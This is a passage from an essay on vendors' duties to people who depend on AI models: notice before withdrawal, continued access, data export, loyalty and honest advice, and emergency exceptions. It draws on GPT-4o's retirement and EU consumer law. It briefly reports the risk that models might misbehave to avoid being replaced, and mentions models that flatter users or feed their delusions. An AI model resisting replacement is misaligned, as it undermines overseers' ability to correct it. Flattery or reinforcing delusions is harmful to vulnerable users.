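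A vendor that invites people to hand over their thinking may therefore owe them some help finding out what they can still do themselves. Vold and Hernández-Orallo suggest planned, temporary removals of the tool, which they compare to taking out hearing aids to learn how poor one's hearing is. A bank has no comparable duty to make its customers practise arithmetic. The evidence for lost ability is strongest for people who are still learning, so the case for the vendor's duty is also strongest for them.

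Many users of GPT-4o came to depend on the model in ways that OpenAI hadn't planned, so invited reliance can't explain everything users felt the company owed them.

### Vulnerability

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that people have special responsibilities towards those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices, even if they never invited that dependence. He thinks this explains what parents owe their children and what professionals owe their clients. On his account, even promises bind mainly because someone else is counting on them. OpenAI's responsibility to a person who can't get through the week without GPT-4o would then depend on how the company's choices could affect that person, regardless of how it had described the product.

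One worry is that people could create obligations for others by being careless. If Marta stakes her whole business on a free chatbot, it would be odd for OpenAI to owe her more than it owes a caterer who sensibly keeps paper records. A defender of Goodin could reply that Marta shares the responsibility, and that the company's share is larger for risks she couldn't have foreseen or reduced. On this view, OpenAI would bear more responsibility for the loss of the model, which Marta couldn't have copied, than for the loss of the sesame note, which she could easily have copied out.

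Goodin is especially concerned about dependence that the stronger party can exploit. Dependence is exploitable when power is unequal, the weaker party needs something to protect their vital interests, they can't get it elsewhere, and the stronger party can withhold it at will. Helen may be in this position with the maker of her glasses. Marta isn't, because Claude and Gemini also plan menus. The people who missed GPT-4o were in this position only if they had a vital need for that particular model, which was probably true of only some of them.

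Because its users are vulnerable, the vendor also has a reason to make them less so. It can do this by making it easier for them to leave, so that a sudden change would hurt them less.

Electricity companies already face rules about disconnecting people who depend on medical equipment, because those people are vulnerable too, so vulnerability alone justifies few duties specific to thinking tools. Carter would disagree, because she thinks these tools concern who people are, which makes the vulnerability deeper. She draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's principle that people in an equal relationship let each other's strong interests constrain their decisions as much as their own do. Applying this principle wouldn't always favour the user. Scheffler had people in mind, not companies, but it is still useful to ask a company's managers whether they give users' interests that much weight.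 It is hard to believe that anyone who did would have removed GPT-4o without a day's notice in August 2025.

### Fiduciary duty

Trustees, lawyers and many financial advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must act in their client's interest and may not profit at the client's expense. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending a version of this duty to large online companies. These companies, like doctors and lawyers, hold sensitive information about people who have to trust them and can't check what they do. Balkin would require confidentiality, care and loyalty, though he would ask less of them than of a doctor. They could still earn money from advertising, but couldn't win users' trust and then use their information against them.

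Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already have duties to the company and its shareholders, which would often conflict with a duty to users. A doctor doesn't normally earn more by making patients worse off, but a social network that sells advertising can profit from keeping people online longer than is good for them. Strict loyalty would make that business impossible, while a looser duty might add little to existing laws against deception. Khan and Pozen also feared the idea would distract governments from stronger measures, such as limiting the companies' size or how they make money.

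Balkin answered that directors' duty to shareholders doesn't entitle them to break the law, so legislators could settle the conflict by passing a law that puts users first. That seems correct, but it leaves open how much loyalty the law should require. Khan and Pozen's criticism applies to some AI products more than others. When Marta pays for a subscription, OpenAI earns money by keeping her satisfied, somewhat as a lawyer does with a client. If she uses a free plan with advertisements, OpenAI's position is closer to that of the social networks Khan and Pozen wrote about.

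The case for a duty of loyalty is strongest when an AI agent spends Marta's money or writes to customers in her name. A human who did either for her would owe her loyalty under the ordinary law of agency, and it would be strange if she lost that protection by using software from a much richer company.

Vendors of thinking tools have an unusually strong reason to keep their own interests out of the answers, because people may use these tools to judge the vendors themselves. If Marta asks ChatGPT whether she should move to Claude, OpenAI's product supplies part of her judgement about OpenAI. She may also have used it to list the pros and cons and to decide what matters to her in an assistant. By contrast, a person who suspects their bank of overcharging can think about it without the bank's help. Financial advisers and estate agents have conflicts of interest too, and might equally owe her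 advice that is free of them, but their clients don't usually do the rest of their thinking with them.

### Notice

The duty to give notice is the easiest to justify, because anyone who has invited others to rely on them can at least warn those people in time. But to give notice, the vendor has to keep an old model running for longer, and it may have to reveal a launch date before it wants to. And if OpenAI announced every small adjustment, Marta would soon stop reading the announcements.

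In the EU, Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) regulates changes to digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. It exempts changes that are necessary to keep the service up to the standard that the contract and the law require. For other changes:

- The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it.
- The consumer must not have to pay extra.
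- The company must tell the consumer about the change in clear terms.
- If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must tell the consumer reasonably in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of getting the information or of the change, whichever is later.

The duty to tell people isn't limited to changes for the worse. If a new personality counts as a change under Article 19, it is hard to see how a company could lawfully introduce one without telling users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. However, the valid reasons for a change can be broad. The directive's preamble mentions a new technical environment, a larger number of users and "other important operational reasons". It also says that harm to the consumer should be judged objectively, by what is normal for services of that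 type. A user who misses a model's warmth might struggle to show that warmth is normal for a chatbot.

The directive covers some services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money, so free users may have these rights too. Marta probably doesn't, because she uses ChatGPT for her business and the directive protects people acting outside their trade. EU countries can extend it to small firms.

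When vendors promise notice before withdrawing a model, it is mostly to programmers who build the model into other products. Anthropic promises these customers at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, and gives the earliest date on which it expects to retire each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is a year after release. Microsoft, which hosts models for business customers, launches each one with a retirement date 18 months away.

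| Who uses the model | Notice before it disappears |
|---|---|
| Programmers, OpenAI's generally available models | At least 6 months |
| Programmers, OpenAI's specialised versions | At least 3 months |
| Programmers, OpenAI's preview models | Sometimes only 2 weeks |
| Programmers, Anthropic's public models | At least 60 days |
| ChatGPT users, GPT-4o in February 2026 | 15 days |

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the notice it gave depended on the type of customer. Programmers got 91 days' notice for the version built for chat. Those who used the original version from May 2024 got six months, and could keep it until October 2026. Programmers need time to test a replacement, and their own customers may depend on the result. A novelist who has spent a year learning to get good dialogue out of GPT-4o also has to test a replacement, but got 15 days' notice, which isn't long for that. The difference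 seems to reflect what customers can demand in a contract more than how much they depend on the model.

These periods don't apply when a model stays in place but behaves differently. A 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers partly covers this. The company promises to email them if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract.

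### Continued access

Article 19 lets consumers cancel a service when a change makes it worse, but this right is of little use to someone who depends on the service, and the people whom the change hurts most may be the least able to leave. The article doesn't require companies to keep the old version available, but it gives them a reason to, since consumers can't cancel if they can go on using that version at no extra cost.

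The best reason for such an obligation is that dependent users are vulnerable, and the best argument against it is cost. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Suppose that keeping an old model available costs $12 million a year, however few people use it. That would be $15 a year for each of the estimated 800,000 people who still chose GPT-4o each day, but $1,500 each if there were only 8,000. A duty to keep a model available therefore has to weaken as its users leave, even though those who remain may need it most.

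A power company can't simply abandon a town, but it can close an old power station as long as the lights stay on. If OpenAI's duty is similar, it owes Marta a model that plans menus, but it may replace that model as often as it likes. This would satisfy her, but not a person who had built a character or a way of working around one particular model. Electricity is the same whichever station it comes from, but models differ a lot. The comparison therefore supports a duty to provide a good replacement, and time to adapt to it, more than a duty to keep every model.

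Anthropic has gone further than this in one respect, by promising to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Only one of its four reasons was the loss to users who value a particular model. The others were research, the risk that models might misbehave to avoid being replaced, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called these steps better than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but said the problem of access to old models remained.

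Storing a retired model's weights doesn't by itself help the people who relied on it, but it does make the withdrawal reversible. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (February 2026) reports that the company retired Opus 3 in January but kept it available to paying users of its Claude app and, by request, to programmers. Anthropic chose the model partly because many people were fond of it, and made no promise to do the same for other models. OpenAI may let some programmers pay for dedicated computers that keep a retired model running, but that doesn't help most people with a $20 subscription.

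The promise to preserve weights would lapse if Anthropic went bankrupt, which is when users might need it most, as users of the Argus II implant discovered. Business customers sometimes guard against a software vendor's bankruptcy by having a third party hold a copy of the program's source code. A third party could also hold a model's weights, but somebody would have to pay to run the model, and a powerful model could be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it.

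Hernández-Orallo and Vold go further and say that people shouldn't lose an extender because they can no longer afford it. This is persuasive in Helen's case, but it would be strange to make one manufacturer pay the whole cost when she can't. Societies usually pay for wheelchairs and hearing aids through insurance or taxes, and they could do the same for her glasses.

### A way to take data out

A right to export data can be justified without a special theory about minds or dependence. Doctors already have to show patients their records, and banks provide statements. The sesame note is useful to Marta wherever she goes, and giving her a copy costs OpenAI almost nothing. The main drawback is that a thief who got into her account could take everything at once.

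Portability law already covers much of her personal data, and the directive adds some rights over other material. Consumers who cancel because a service has got worse can ask for the content they provided or created with it, free of charge and in a common machine-readable format. The company must generally also stop using that content. There are exceptions for content that is useful only within the service and for content that the company can't easily separate from other data. A company might argue that the first exception covers a long set of instructions written for one character because they are worthless with any other model, but users might find that another model could use them quite well.

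### No covert steering

A company that secretly takes money to have its assistant recommend a wholesaler's fish wrongs every user it steers, including someone using the assistant for the first time. The best explanation is that the company owes its users ordinary honesty, as a shop does its customers. Dependence makes the wrong worse because people who use an assistant all day receive more of the slanted advice. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, even a warning didn't help participants correct for the slant.

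It would be impossible to ban every kind of influence, because a model's makers have to choose which answers to encourage. A narrower rule would forbid a company to favour its own interests, or those of anyone who pays it, without telling the user. Honest vendors would lose little money, though they would have to pay for outsiders to inspect their instructions and training. EU consumer law already treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if it affects what people buy. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A slight preference for one wholesaler's sea bass would probably not be harmful enough for that ban to apply, so consumer law matters more for everyday steering.

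### Loyalty

A vendor could be disloyal to its users without steering them covertly. It could announce that its agent buys only from shops that pay a commission, or design the assistant to end every answer with a question that keeps people typing. Loyalty would forbid at least some of this conduct, and fiduciary duty is the best basis for requiring loyalty.

Loyalty would be expensive for a company that depends on advertising or on the time people spend with its product. It could also make a company too sure that it knows what is good for its users. Chen wanted her Doubao character back even though she said it had kept her stuck. A company acting on her wishes would have restored it, but one acting on its own view of her welfare might have refused. Human fiduciaries face this problem too, but they can discuss it with the client, which is harder for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

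A narrow duty of loyalty avoids most of this difficulty. When an assistant gives Marta advice or acts for her, the vendor shouldn't let its own profit count against her interests as she understands them. This leaves her free to make choices that others think unwise. The duty would also apply when she asks ChatGPT about its competitors.

Current rules generally require less. OpenAI says its European terms commit it to providing its services with reasonable skill and care and to acting with professional diligence. People expect roughly the same of a plumber, who must do the job properly but doesn't have to tell customers that a rival would charge less.

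### When the vendor has to act at once

All these duties can conflict with safety. If a model starts giving people instructions for making a poison, its vendor shouldn't have to wait 60 days to withdraw it. OpenAI's notice periods therefore don't apply when safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal, although the company promises as much notice as reasonably possible. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice in an emergency. Article 19 has no exception specifically for emergencies, but urgent security fixes will often be among the changes it exempts. "Reasonably in advance" may also mean a very short time if the danger is great.

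The consent rule works badly in these cases because a user can't consent to a danger on other people's behalf. Marta may decide what risks to take with her own menus, but she can't decide for a stranger that the recipe for the poison should stay available.

An immediate withdrawal is harder to justify when the danger is to the users themselves, because some of them will prefer the risk. Carter discusses a similar problem in the United Kingdom, where people with dementia are often forced to leave their homes for care, although they may have arranged those homes to make up for their failing memories. She doesn't think this is always wrong, but she wants a very good justification and strict checks on whoever makes the decision. A vendor that withdraws a companion from lonely people for their own good should meet a similar standard.

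Acting quickly can also do harm. Doctors often reduce a drug's dose gradually when a patient is dependent on it, because stopping suddenly may be more dangerous than continuing for a few weeks. Some Replika users were in serious distress after its overnight change. A vendor that acts to protect vulnerable users therefore has to consider how the withdrawal will affect them, and it can often limit the harm by removing less.

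| Problem | What the vendor can do at once | What users can keep |
|---|---|---|
| A security hole | Fix it and explain afterwards | The whole service |
| An update that makes the model flatter people | Restore the previous version | The model they had before |
| Dangerous answers on one subject | Block that subject openly | The model for everything else |
| A model that feeds some users' delusions | Close it to new users and restrict the riskiest conversations | Limited access while they find help or a replacement |
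| A danger that the vendor can't contain | Withdraw the model | Their notes and past chats |

An exception for safety is also easy to abuse if the vendor alone decides when it applies. A company that wants to save money by retiring an old model could claim that the model is unsafe. The vendor should at least have to state its reason publicly and let an independent body examine the evidence later. OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring GPT-4o in 2026 may have been good, but none was an emergency, so safety can't justify giving ChatGPT users only 15 days' notice.

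In a real emergency, a vendor may have no time to give notice, so it has to do most of what it can for its users beforehand. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that anyone who certifies an extender examine both how it performs and what happens when it changes or stops working. They also want designers to make extenders that people can lose without being disabled. For ChatGPT, a simple first step could be to keep a current copy of the memory list on the user's phone. Marta would still lose her menu planner on a busy Friday, but she could look up Mr Linden and see that he can't eat sesame.
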